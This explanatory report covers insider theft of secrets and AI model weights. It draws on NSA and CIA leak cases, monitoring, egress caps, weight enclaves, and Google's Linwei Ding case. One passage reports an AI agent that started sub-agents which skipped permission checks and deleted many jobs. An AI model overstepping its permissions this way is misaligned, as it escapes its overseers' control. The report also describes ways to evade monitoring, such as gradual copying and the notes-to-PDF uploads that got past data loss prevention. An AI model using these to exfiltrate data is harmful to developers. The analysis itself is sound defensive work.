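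| Use technology to oversee privileged users | Not effectively done |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not done |
| Reduce the number of people allowed to transfer data with removable media | Not done |

The auditors chose these seven measures because they thought them especially important for security, so the results may not be typical of all 40. But the unfinished measures concerned the powers that Snowden had used.

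At three of the four sites, the auditors found unlocked server racks and other unsecured equipment inside the data centres. A two-person rule at the door offers less protection if nobody watches what people do inside.

The NSA's attempt to cut its number of privileged users shows how persistently access grows. Before the leak, the agency did not know how many it had. Officials had tracked them in a spreadsheet, which they could no longer produce. In the summer of 2013 the agency removed privileged access from some users and made them apply to get it back. It then reported a reduction, although it had no reliable earlier figure for comparison. The number rose steadily once people began to re-enrol and was still rising in 2016.

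Much the same thing happened with the staff who were allowed to move data on removable media. The old list had become corrupted, so in early 2014 the NSA required everyone who wanted this right to request it. The number of requests was below an estimate that officials admitted they could not support, and they counted the difference as a success. The number of approved people grew over the next 12 months, but the public version of the audit redacts the figures, so outsiders can't tell by how much.

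The NSA replied that its mission changed daily and that policy had moved towards a "need to share". It called its overall progress "a good news story" and said that no measure could remove all risk. The DoD Inspector General accepted the last point and agreed that the agency had been working under pressure after the leak. But the agency still ended up with more privileged users than it had just after its purge, despite fresh evidence of what an administrator could do, a deadline from its director and close attention from Congress.

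### The theft of the CIA's hacking tools

In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing documents about the CIA's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. The source was Joshua Schulte, a CIA software engineer, whom a jury convicted in 2022. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (October 2017) calls the leak the largest data loss in the agency's history. A redacted version of the report became public after prosecutors used it in a court case and the Justice Department gave it to a senator, according to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

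The tools were on DevLAN, a separate network where the CIA's hackers developed software. Users shared administrator passwords and could open old data indefinitely. The network had no effective controls on removable media, and most of the sensitive tools were not in compartments. The unit's managers had prioritized building new tools over protecting them.

DevLAN nevertheless complied with all the agency's requirements at the time. The CIA monitored users on its main office network but did not require monitoring on "mission systems", the specialised networks that individual units ran. Its regular security reviews of privileged users also focused on the main network. The task force blamed resource choices and "cultural resistance" for the delay in extending monitoring to mission systems.

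The CIA could not work out how much Schulte took because the network's records were so poor. The task force estimated at least 180 gigabytes and as much as 34 terabytes, or between 11.6 million and 2.2 billion pages. CPO Magazine gives the loss as 34 terabytes, which is the top of that range.

The theft happened in the spring of 2016, and the CIA learned of it about a year later from WikiLeaks. The task force wrote that if a foreign state had taken the data and not published it, the agency might still not have known.

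The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the "Gold" folder, which contained the final versions of the tools. The folder was better protected than the rest of the network, but it was also several terabytes in size and therefore harder to export, so it's unclear how much the access controls helped.

### How user activity monitoring works

User activity monitoring software logs events on computers and servers, such as logins, searches, file openings, printing and copying to a portable drive. Other software uses these logs to build a baseline of normal activity for each user or for people in similar jobs, and sends an alert when someone departs from it. A human analyst reviews the alert and decides whether to dismiss it, ask the employee's manager or cut off access.

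Monitoring can fail at each step. The CIA's DevLAN network lacked adequate logs. Software that flags departures from a user's normal behavior works poorly for administrators such as Snowden, whose normal work includes moving large amounts of data. A patient thief can also start by copying small amounts, so that the software comes to treat the copying as normal. And nobody seems to have read the logs of Jack Teixeira's searches in time.

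Human review takes a lot of staff time because thieves are so rare. Suppose an agency has 10,000 users, one of whom is a thief, and its software flags 1 percent of users each day. Analysts then have about 100 people to check every day, and on most days all of them are innocent. At half an hour each, the checks take 50 hours a day, which is more than six full-time analysts can do. Raising the threshold for flagging users would reduce this work but make the agency more likely to miss the thief. The published parts of the NSA audit and the CIA report give no measured false-alarm or detection rates, so it is unclear how close this example is to real systems.

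Monitoring runs every day, which gives it one advantage over a polygraph. A thief on a monitored network risks an alert each time he copies something, while a spy who passes a polygraph may not face another for years.

Whether an alert stops a theft depends largely on whether the response comes before the copying finishes. At one gigabit per second, a common office network speed, copying 180 gigabytes takes 24 minutes and copying 34 terabytes takes just over three days. An analyst who reads yesterday's alerts each morning would be too late for the smaller theft but might interrupt the larger one. Software can block a transfer automatically, but then every false alarm interrupts somebody's work, and the people affected will press for exceptions.

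Monitoring is more dependable once investigators have a lead, as they did with Laatsch after a tip and with Teixeira after his documents spread. In the cases described so far, no software alert is known to have started the investigation. These cases may understate what monitoring achieves, since an agency that stops a thief early may dismiss him without publicity. The prospect of an alert may also deter some people. The CIA task force wrote that monitoring and server audits could have deterred and detected the theft and "possibly prevented" it.

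### Where strict control is easier

Nuclear weapons handling is the usual example of access control that works. American rules generally forbid anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon, and there is no publicly known case of an insider stealing a complete one. But public case studies of insiders at nuclear facilities are scarce, as Camp notes, so outsiders can't tell how often the rules have stopped someone or how often staff have broken them.

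Even so, strict rules are likely to work better for protecting warheads. Few people need to touch a warhead, and only for a few purposes, such as inspecting it, moving it or replacing a part. Their superiors can write down each procedure in advance, and the second person can check that the steps are followed. The tasks change slowly, so the list of people who need access does too. Hardly anyone suddenly needs access to a weapon, so refusing it rarely holds up work. And nobody can copy a warhead, so a theft leaves an empty space that the next inspection should reveal.

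Designing a weapon is not routine work, and Groves had to relax need-to-know at Los Alamos to get it done. An organisation that wants controls as strict as those around a warhead has to find the parts of its work that are already routine, or redesign the work so that few people need access to the secret.

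## Would an AI insider take the weights or the know-how?

An insider at an AI developer could take the model weights or the algorithmic insights, meaning the methods and design know-how that make the developer's models better or cheaper. Strict controls are at least practical for weights, because the developer can keep them on a small number of guarded servers. It can't confine the insights this way, because its researchers use them every day. The insider's choice depends partly on the buyer, since stolen weights are a finished model and stolen insights help build new ones.

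### Two assets compared

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work on weights to cover know-how. It relies heavily on the views of 20 experts, so its conclusions are mostly informed judgments rather than measurements of actual thefts.

| | Model weights | Algorithmic insights |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Terabytes for the largest models | From a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code |
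| Can a person remember it? | No | Often, at least the main idea |
| Who needs it? | Many people use the model, but few need the file | Often many researchers and engineers |
| Is a partial copy useful? | Usually not very | Yes, since one method can improve a model by itself |
| How fast does it lose value? | Newer models soon overtake it, but it can still do everything it could before | Within weeks or over years, depending on when others find it |

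A terabyte of weights contains 500 billion numbers if each takes up two bytes, and reading them aloud at one a second would take almost 16,000 years. Even the most valuable insights can be small enough to explain over the phone. For example, modern language models depend on the attention mechanism, a way for a model to relate each word to the others around it. Experts at RAND's workshop thought an idea like that could leak through a casual conversation at a party.

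Some know-how, such as the full code of a training system, is too bulky for anyone to memorise, although an engineer who had worked on the system might be able to rebuild much of it elsewhere.

Most people who work with a model don't need to copy its weights. RAND suggests giving them an interface that lets them use the model but makes copying difficult. More people need to know the model's architecture, including the researchers who look for improvements and the engineers who make it run efficiently.

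The number of people with full access matters a great deal. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, interviewed the lead author of RAND's earlier report. Nevo imagined a chief executive who is 98 percent sure of each of 50 employees. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one leaks the weights is:

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64 percent

With ten employees, the risk of a leak would be about 18 percent. The 98 percent figure is only an illustration and may be too pessimistic. Fewer than one in 100,000 cleared Americans are known to have spied, though few of them could have taken a single file worth hundreds of millions of dollars. If each employee had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking, the risk with 50 people would be about 5 percent.

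A partial copy of the weights is usually of little use, because a model processes text through a sequence of layers, each of which depends on the ones before it. If a third of the layers were missing, the output would probably be nonsense. A thief with enough computing power might still repair a small gap through further training, or learn something about the model's design from an incomplete file.

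Know-how is much easier to use piece by piece than weights are. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to make the model more helpful. Someone who stole the technique before it was published would not have had a model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards.

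### Why know-how is hard to contain

RAND's security scale has five levels. From the second level up, developers keep weights only on servers, which rules out many ways of stealing them. Know-how is harder to centralise because researchers have code on their own machines, write documents, discuss results in chat channels and meetings, and remember what they learn. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that fully isolating know-how would be extremely difficult and might be impossible.

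They recommend compartments instead. At the fourth level, no single insider should be able to access all of a company's insights, and at the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. They acknowledge that this is particularly hard in AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas. Oppenheimer made much the same argument for open discussion at Los Alamos.

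Even perfect compartments would not stop employees from taking what they know to a new job. The experts thought that even amateurs could feasibly obtain insights through former employees. A researcher who joins a competitor may not realise that their usual way of setting up training runs is a trade secret. Companies can use nondisclosure agreements and exit interviews to explain what people may not share, but people who leave will still have the knowledge.

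### Cases at Google and OpenAI

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, took know-how in the form of files. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files covered the chips in Google's AI supercomputers and the software that makes thousands of those chips work together. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Ding later founded a company in China and circulated a document about Google's computing platform that included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

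A jury convicted Ding of trade secret theft and economic espionage in January 2026. In August a judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade secret convictions stood, and the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

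Ding's uploads gave prosecutors evidence they would not have had if he had relied on his memory of how the systems worked. But he uploaded files for almost a year before he stopped.

In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with trying to obtain secrets from conversations. They allege that he hid a recording device inside toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. If he did, he could have recorded executives discussing the company's technology but could not have obtained a model's weights that way.

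These cases don't show that insiders generally prefer know-how. More employees have access to know-how than to weights, and a successful theft of weights might still be secret.

### Fuchs, Snowden and Schulte

Klaus Fuchs is the closest historical match for an insider who takes algorithmic insights. He knew much of the secret from memory, but the Soviet Union still needed uranium and reactors to use it, much as the buyer of a training method needs chips, data and engineers.

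The comparison fails in two respects. AI researchers often move between competitors, whereas Fuchs could not have resigned from Los Alamos and taken a better-paid job at a Soviet laboratory. An AI method may also lose its value within weeks if a rival discovers it independently, while the design Fuchs passed on was still valuable when the Soviets tested their copy four years after the American test.

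Edward Snowden, who could copy files in bulk without reading them, is a better match for someone who takes weights. But his files were separate documents, each useful by itself. If the NSA had stopped him halfway, it would have kept about half of them secret, whereas stopping a thief halfway through copying a model would probably protect nearly all of the model's value.

The case of Joshua Schulte, the CIA engineer, is closer to weight theft in one respect, because he took material on working hacking tools. But each tool worked on its own, so even part of the collection was valuable. Software makers could also fix the flaws once they learned of them, as with the exploits Peter Williams sold, but there is no equivalent fix for a stolen model.

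### One completed copy

A spy who passes ten reports a month for ten years gives away 1,200 reports. If investigators arrest him after a year, they prevent the loss of 1,080. If an insider needs five days to copy a model, stopping him on the fourth day prevents almost all of the loss. Once he has passed on the whole file, arresting him does nothing to protect that model, whether the arrest comes a week or a year later.

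The long careers of many spies are therefore worse news for weights than for intelligence reports.

The irreversible leaks that RAND mentions were of Meta's Llama and Mistral's Miqu. Someone posted Llama's weights online in 2023, and an employee of a Mistral customer posted Miqu in 2024. Neither company had guarded its model closely. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that Meta had given Llama to almost anyone who asked and had planned to release it anyway. The leaks are therefore poor evidence of how hard it is to steal a well-protected model, but neither company could get its model back.

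A late arrest still has some value. An insider who keeps his job could steal each new model as the company finishes it, so catching him protects the next one. The company also learns which model was stolen and can warn the government.

Some intelligence losses are just as sudden. Once Aldrich Ames had given Moscow the name of an American source, a later arrest could not undo the disclosure. A compact algorithmic insight may also be lost in a single conversation. But a spy or researcher with much more to tell has to keep talking, so investigators who catch them partway can still protect the rest.

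### Does a stolen model age too quickly to matter?

Developers improve their models quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that better methods have made computing power about three times as effective each year, while the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. Together, these trends increase effective computing power about 15-fold a year. A thief who steals today's best model and can't improve it will soon fall well behind.

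How much a stolen model's ageing matters depends on what the thief wants. Nevo accepts that ageing matters in economic competition between countries, but thinks a stolen model could still put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise be. A group far behind gains more than a close rival. The thief could also use the stolen model's answers to help train its own models, a technique called distillation.

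Ageing matters much less for deliberate harm. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it can still do so after its developer releases a better one. Safety training offers little protection, because a thief with the weights can remove it through further training. Ageing might reduce the danger more in cybersecurity, since defenders could use newer models to find and fix the flaws that an older model can exploit.

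If a model loses most of its commercial value within a year, the likely harm from some thefts is smaller. But a late arrest is also less useful, because a thief arrested after a year has already had most of the benefit.

### Could a thief afford to run it?

Running one copy of a leading model takes far less computing capacity than training it. A terabyte of weights would fit in the memory of 13 Nvidia H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each, although running the model would take some extra memory. By RAND's 2024 estimate, generating roughly 750 million words would cost up to $5,000. A small group would probably pay more per word than a large company that keeps its chips busy, and newer models may cost more to run.

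The objection is stronger if the thief wants to serve millions of customers or run thousands of copies as automated researchers, because that requires large data centres. A state might have them. A criminal gang almost certainly wouldn't, but it wouldn't need them if it only wanted help with one attack.

Computing capacity is a bigger obstacle for someone who steals know-how than for someone who steals weights, because they still have to train a model. Better methods reduce the computing needed, but it remains substantial. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of one of its models. That excluded earlier research and experiments, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. A thief without such resources could still sell the know-how to someone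 who had them.

An insider's beliefs may also affect the choice. An employee who thinks AI should be free to everyone has a reason to take the weights and publish them. Nevo expects skilled recruiters to exploit such beliefs, for example by pretending to share the employee's cause.

A criminal group with a few dozen chips would have little use for a training method and would probably want the weights. A state or company that already trains large models could use either, and might pay more for the know-how because it could use that in every later model.

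## Would the size of the weight files stop an insider?

A researcher can memorise a training method but not a trillion numbers, so an insider who wants the weights has to move a very large file. How long that takes depends on how fast data can leave the place where the file is stored, and the developer can control that rate.

### The arithmetic

Engineers call the numbers in a model its parameters. The size of the file is:

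size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with one trillion parameters takes up one terabyte at one byte per parameter, or two terabytes at two bytes. Developers of closed models generally don't publish their parameter counts, but Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described the weights it protects as "multi-terabyte" in a risk report of February 2026. The calculations below use one terabyte because it is a round figure, though it is probably low for a leading model.

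The time needed to copy a file is its size divided by the transfer rate. Network speeds are measured in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits, so a terabyte is eight trillion bits.

| Outgoing rate | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Share of 1 terabyte that leaves in a 63-hour weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 4.4 hours | All of it |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 18.5 days | 28% |
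| 254 kilobits a second | 1 year | 2 years | 0.7% |
| 100 kilobits a second | 2.5 years | 5.1 years | 0.3% |

A developer can also choose the delay it wants and calculate the speed cap from it. One terabyte is eight trillion bits and a year has about 31.5 million seconds, so a cap of about 254 kilobits a second would make a one-terabyte copy take a year. That is between four and five times the speed of an old dial-up modem.

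These times assume that the thief uses the whole connection day and night, leaving none for legitimate work, so a thief who used less of it would take longer. But research published in 2026 finds that a thief could shorten the theft by compressing the weights, so a developer should set its cap well below the rate that the file size alone suggests.

The cap also has to be low enough for the smallest model worth protecting. Under the one-year cap, an insider would need only 11 days to copy out a model with 30 billion parameters stored at one byte each.

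### Why the cap has to be in hardware

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a system in a given time, and therefore how much an attacker can take in that time. It slows every transfer, whoever makes it and whatever reason they give. Monitoring software, by contrast, has to tell a thief's transfers from everyone else's, which is hard when the thief is an administrator like Snowden.

The cap works only if the insider can't raise it. Somebody has the right to change a software limit, and a person with the kind of rights Peter Williams had at Trenchant could raise it for a night, or exempt one server, and then restore the old setting.

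In their draft standard for the highest security level, Thiergart and colleagues therefore call for limits enforced by hardware. The simplest version to imagine is a device on the only cable out of the room that cannot transmit faster than the limit, whatever instructions it receives. To get around it, someone would have to enter the room and replace the device or run a second cable. Guards and coworkers are much more likely to notice that than a changed line in a configuration file. The people who install and maintain the device become privileged users, but only a few are needed, and they rarely have to touch it.

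The cap applies only to outgoing data. Training data and code can still come in quickly, so the measure is less disruptive than it sounds.

### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic announced egress limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes more than 100 new security controls. Many followed established practice at other careful organisations, but Anthropic considered the egress limits more unusual and experimental, and called them "preliminary".

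The limits restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold the weights. Security systems also monitor for unusual bandwidth use and can block suspicious traffic. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to finish copying the weights before someone noticed.

The company also reported that setting the limits required it to learn what data was leaving its internal systems, which helped it detect and respond to problems. This is easy to believe, because a company that doesn't know its normal traffic can't impose a low cap without cutting off somebody's legitimate work.

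Anthropic's announcements don't give the rate, so outsiders can't calculate whether a copy would take days or years. Anthropic has good reason to withhold it, because thieves could use it to work out how much time they would need. In February 2026 the company claimed only that the limits made a large theft "more time-consuming and detectable".

The egress limits were still among the ten controls that Anthropic listed in the summer of 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's report. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so the public doesn't know whether the egress limits have an important exception.

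ASL-3 is also not meant to stop the insiders who could most easily take the weights. Anthropic excludes "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The definition doesn't require any particular skill, so it covers an ordinary engineer who can request access for an afternoon. The egress limits would probably slow such a person too, but Anthropic doesn't claim that its protections as a whole would stop them.

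Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside, and that it saw egress limits as a step towards that. According to *Previous goals*, an archive of Anthropic's security plans, the company intended to test isolated networks on a very small scale, with matching physical security. In May 2026 it postponed the first phase to speed up more basic improvements. After early discussions, it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

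Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that by 19 October 2026 staff had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, and that the company planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". Anthropic had not focused on matching physical security because it preferred to put the effort into other work. On the same day it added a goal on the physical security of its data centres, which is more pressing because it is now building its own.

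### Weight enclaves

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues is much stricter than anything Anthropic has reported. They propose developing, training and internally using the most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, isolated areas called weight enclaves would hold the systems that need direct access to the weights.

Those systems train the model, run it, adjust it, or let researchers study its inner workings. Only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed may run in the enclave. Nobody can try out a new program at a terminal there, which removes one of the easiest ways for an engineer to misuse legitimate access. Experiments, including those that AI models design and carry out themselves, run elsewhere on the wider network.

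The cap sits at the enclave's boundary. Thiergart and colleagues leave the number to each developer, which should choose it according to the size of its models and the attackers it fears. They suggest several ways to live with a low one:

- put systems that need a lot of data from the model inside the enclave, so that the data never crosses the boundary
- remove the working notes that a model writes before its answer, and send out only the answer
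- combine many results and send out the summary
- send out the outline of an experiment and have a less capable model outside fill in the details

The design assumes that the weights are much larger than the output people need from the model. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a developer would need other controls if this stopped being true. That could happen if small models became dangerous enough to need this protection or if the useful output grew very large.

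The main drawback is that the rule makes it harder to train one model across several buildings. Each enclave has to be in a single building, no network may link two enclaves directly, and any transfer too big for the cap has to travel on encrypted drives. Training across buildings requires them to exchange large amounts of data, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that it may be infeasible under their rule. They speculatively suggest a form of training in which the sites would exchange updates by drive once a day. A developer that trains in one very large building would lose little by adopting the rule, but one that already trains across several sites might have to redesign the process or abandon the cap.

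### Customers need the output

A company that sells access to a model needs outbound bandwidth to send its answers. Suppose a million people are reading answers at once, each at four words a second. At about six bytes per word, including the space, the text alone needs about 192 megabits a second. If the company capped outbound traffic at that rate, a terabyte could leave in less than 12 hours. Images, audio and the long outputs of automated agents would need far more bandwidth.

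An internal research team needs much less bandwidth. The one-year cap of 254 kilobits a second allows about 5,300 words a second, enough for roughly 1,300 people reading at once. The cap would be more restrictive for a laboratory where thousands of AI agents do the research, because agents read faster than people.

The network Thiergart and colleagues describe has no outside connections, so a model in it cannot serve the public. They largely avoid this problem because their main example is a developer close to automating its own research, whose best model is worth more used inside the company than sold.

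That separation is hard to keep when the secret model and the product are the same file. According to the blogger, Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation because of its hacking ability, but the model has the same weights as Fable 5, which Anthropic released more widely with stronger filters. The filters limit what customers can get the model to do, but they don't reduce the number of servers that hold the weights, and someone who stole the weights from one of those servers would have the model without the filters.

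Compressing the answers would allow a lower cap. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Harvard, Cambridge and Anthropic tested several ways to do this. In one, the sender and the receiver have the same small language model, which predicts the text piece by piece. Text that the small model predicts well takes very few bits to send. Ordinary compression software reduces most text to about a third of its size, and earlier work with language models reached about a tenth on text such as Wikipedia articles. Rinberg and colleagues roughly halved the size again by adapting the small model to particular subjects. Asking the large model for a shorter version of its answer and compressing that brought the size down to about 3 percent of the original.

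For the million readers, compression to a tenth would extend the time to copy a terabyte from 12 hours to nearly 5 days, and compression to 3 percent to about 16 days. This is a real gain, but 16 days is still far short of a year.

The paper's title refers to a more extreme method. A small model drafts an answer and sends the large model ten yes-or-no questions about it, and the large model sends back only the ten replies. On problems that the large model could solve but the small one could not, the method recovered 7 to 72 percent of the answers, depending on the test.

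But much of the gain came from letting the small model reason for longer. On school maths problems, it recovered 23 percent with the large model's replies and 19 percent when it answered its own questions. On harder competition problems, it did slightly better on its own. Rinberg and colleagues ran this comparison to separate the effect of the replies from that of the extra reasoning. The results suggest that a developer should count on ordinary compression rather than ten-bit answers when it sets a cap.

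### Copies at other sites

The developer also has to send each new model's weights to every place that will run it. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was available directly from Anthropic and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Sending one terabyte within a day takes about 93 megabits a second, which is 365 times the one-year cap.

The developer therefore needs an approved fast route for the weights that is exempt from the cap. The developer can restrict this route to certain destinations and encrypt the file in transit. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it used technical controls to stop anyone writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter. These precautions are sensible, but they depend on settings and permissions, which makes the protection more complicated than a slow cable.

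A cap on outbound data at the developer's own building also doesn't protect a copy of the weights in a cloud company's building, where the machines are maintained by staff the developer didn't hire. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent security controls. The examples it published in 2025 include access approvals, audit logs and protection against insiders, but not egress limits. The list was not exhaustive, so partners may have such limits.

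According to the August 2026 account, Anthropic expects its exposure to increase as it adds computing capacity at providers whose security varies. It also expects the incentive to steal weights to rise as it closes other routes to unrestricted use of its models.

A developer could divide its customers among more sites and give each site a lower bandwidth cap. With ten sites, each would need a tenth of the bandwidth, and a thief at one site would take ten times as long to steal the weights. But the developer would have ten copies of the weights to guard, and an insider with access to all of them could take a different part from each. The developer therefore has to add up the caps at all its sites when it estimates how long a theft would take.

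### A drive in a pocket

Network limits don't affect data carried out on a drive, and a terabyte fits on one small enough for a pocket. If someone fills the drive and walks out within an hour, the data leaves the building at an average of 2.2 gigabits a second, almost 9,000 times the one-year cap.

Insiders have often carried files out on physical media. Manning used rewritable discs and Williams used a portable drive, so a cap on network traffic would not have slowed either of them. A cap would have been more relevant to Linwei Ding's uploads from Google, but he took documents, which are small.

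An egress limit therefore also needs physical controls. The developer has to disable the ports on machines that can reach the weights, keep personal devices out, and search people as they leave. It also has to account for the data centre's own drives, because worn-out drives are routinely replaced and a technician taking one to be destroyed has a legitimate reason to carry it out. Anthropic's controls include procedures for destroying old media securely.

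Thiergart and colleagues would put the sensitive network inside windowless, shielded rooms where wireless devices are banned. Everyone would enter and leave through a vestibule with interlocking doors, which stops one person from slipping in behind another. The doors control who passes through, but finding a small drive in someone's coat also requires a search.

Their rule on large transfers also creates a risk. If encrypted drives full of weights regularly travel between enclaves, guards will get used to seeing drives leave. A thief could take a drive from a legitimate shipment or add one to it. Encryption should make the stolen drive useless if the thief can't reach the keys. The developer would also need to number the drives, count them at both ends and keep the list of people who may carry them short. The NSA did not manage to keep a similar list short after Snowden's leaks.

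Strict searches are more practical at a data centre than at an office. Most researchers never need to enter the building where their models run, so the guards might have to search a few dozen technicians a day instead of thousands of employees. Keeping each enclave in one building also leaves fewer doors to watch. These arguments make it more worrying that Anthropic's prototype of an isolated network gave little attention to physical security, because carrying the weights out of the building becomes the obvious way to steal them once the network route is slow.

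### What the extra time is worth

A cap on transfer speed makes larger weight files take longer to copy, but a thief can wait if nobody is looking for a theft. If the cap made copying a one-terabyte model take a year, someone who went unnoticed for nearly 11 months, as Snowden did, could have copied about 90 percent of it, and someone who lasted about three years, as Williams did, could have copied three such models. For copying one model to take six years, the length of the shortest career among the quiet spies described earlier, the cap would have to be about 42 kilobits a second.

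The delay has some value even if nobody notices the theft, since a commercial rival would end up with an older model. The cap also makes a theft easier to notice. A thief who wants to finish in a year has to use nearly all of the permitted bandwidth throughout, and the company's own staff would soon complain that their results were arriving slowly. Using less bandwidth would make the theft take longer. Thiergart and colleagues also want developers to keep accounts of their bandwidth. If the systems in an enclave produced two gigabytes of approved output in a day and three gigabytes left, somebody should find out what the extra gigabyte was. This check is more straightforward than most monitoring of insiders because it doesn't require judging any employee's character or habits.

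Someone still has to look at the accounts. The August 2026 document describes an incident in which an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The company's monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the agents, and staff found out only because the jobs were gone. The gap was in monitoring AI use, not network traffic, but copying a file leaves the original in place, so no missing file would alert staff to the theft.

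A fast response matters less when the cap is low. At a gigabit a second, the copy takes two hours, and only an automatic block could stop it. At 254 kilobits a second, an analyst can spend a day checking whether an alert is real before disconnecting anything, and the thief gets about a quarter of one percent of the file in that time. If the alert arrives on Friday evening and nobody reads it until Monday morning, the thief still has less than 1 percent of the weights.

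The analyst then needs the authority to cut the connection, even if that interrupts an expensive training run or annoys a senior colleague. If the suspect has as much say in the response as Williams had at Trenchant, a slow connection only delays the theft.

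## What do AI laboratories do about insiders now?

Google and OpenAI keep records of what their employees do at work, and in two recent criminal cases those records helped identify a suspect. But prosecutors say both suspects had already collected confidential material before anyone looked closely. A task force that includes security staff from leading laboratories has proposed much stricter rules for people with access to model weights, but the rules are still a draft.

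### Where the laboratories stand

In a conference talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) informally estimated where AI laboratories stood on RAND's security scale. No laboratory had publicly stated its own level at the time. She thought most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, a few advanced ones might have begun on SL4, and some were still much lower. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which drafted the standard on weight enclaves, so she deals with these companies directly. But she gave no evidence for individual companies, and her estimate dates from May 2025.

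She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own machines, including laptops, although she expected this to become less common. SL2 permits weights only on servers, so a laboratory that allowed laptop copies in 2025 had not fully met it, and an employee there might have been able to take a model home on a laptop.

Anthropic acknowledges that its ASL-3 protections are not meant to stop the employees with the easiest access to the weights. ASL-3 is different from SL3 on RAND's scale, which Thiergart describes as the level for criminal syndicates and insider threats. ASL-3 protections could therefore work as Anthropic intended and still fall short of SL3.

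### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding, the Google engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets, took designs and software for AI data centres. Google had data loss prevention software, which is meant to spot confidential files leaving a company's network. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, Ding got around it by copying text from Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading the PDFs to a personal account.

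He began on 21 May 2022 with 129 files, according to The Wire China's report on his trial. By December 2023 he had uploaded more than 14,000 pages, including 4,374 screenshots. This method works well for documents but would not work for weights, because a trillion numbers are too many to paste into a notes app.

The indictment also says that Ding, while still employed at Google, was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and met investors there on behalf of a start-up that had offered to make him its chief technology officer.

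Google had a good chance to catch Ding in early December 2023, when its security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 files from his work computer to his personal account. Some of the files contained information about other employees, so the staff suspected that he was about to change jobs and recruit colleagues. On 8 December a Google investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video. Ding was in China, where it was one in the morning. Fuller later testified that the room was very dark and that he had the impression Ding was not in the office.

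Ding said he had no other job and was not looking for one. He signed an affidavit stating that he had deleted any confidential Google documents from his own devices, and Fuller closed the case.

That same day, another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in the United States to make it look as if he was there. According to the indictment, quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024), Ding had asked for this, and the colleague also scanned the badge on 4 and 6 December. If Fuller had compared the badge records with the call, he might have caught the lie. A full search of the laptop's logs would have shown hundreds of uploads, but Google did not run one until three weeks later.

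Fuller's response would have been reasonable for an ordinary employee preparing to leave, and most people who upload a few dozen files are probably not thieves. But he relied on the suspect's own account. The CIA examiner who passed Aldrich Ames in 1986 made a similar mistake by accepting a plausible explanation for a suspicious reaction.

On 29 December Google received a tip about Ding's activities in Beijing, where he had presented himself as the head of his own AI company at an investors' event. Security staff then reviewed his laptop's logs and alerted the FBI within days. Agents searched his home on 6 January 2024. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he had downloaded the stolen files to his own computer in December, less than two weeks before he resigned.

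Ding was convicted in January 2026 on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions but upheld those for trade secret theft. Prosecutors had offered no evidence that Ding sent the secrets to anyone. His lawyers argued that the files were personal notes to help him remember his work.

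Each of the remaining counts carried up to ten years in prison. The usual sentencing range was zero to six months, but according to NDTV Profit, Chhabria thought this did not fully reflect how serious the theft was. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to just under a year. Ding also received two years of supervised release and must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). MLex reports that he is appealing and that the State Department has sanctioned his business network.

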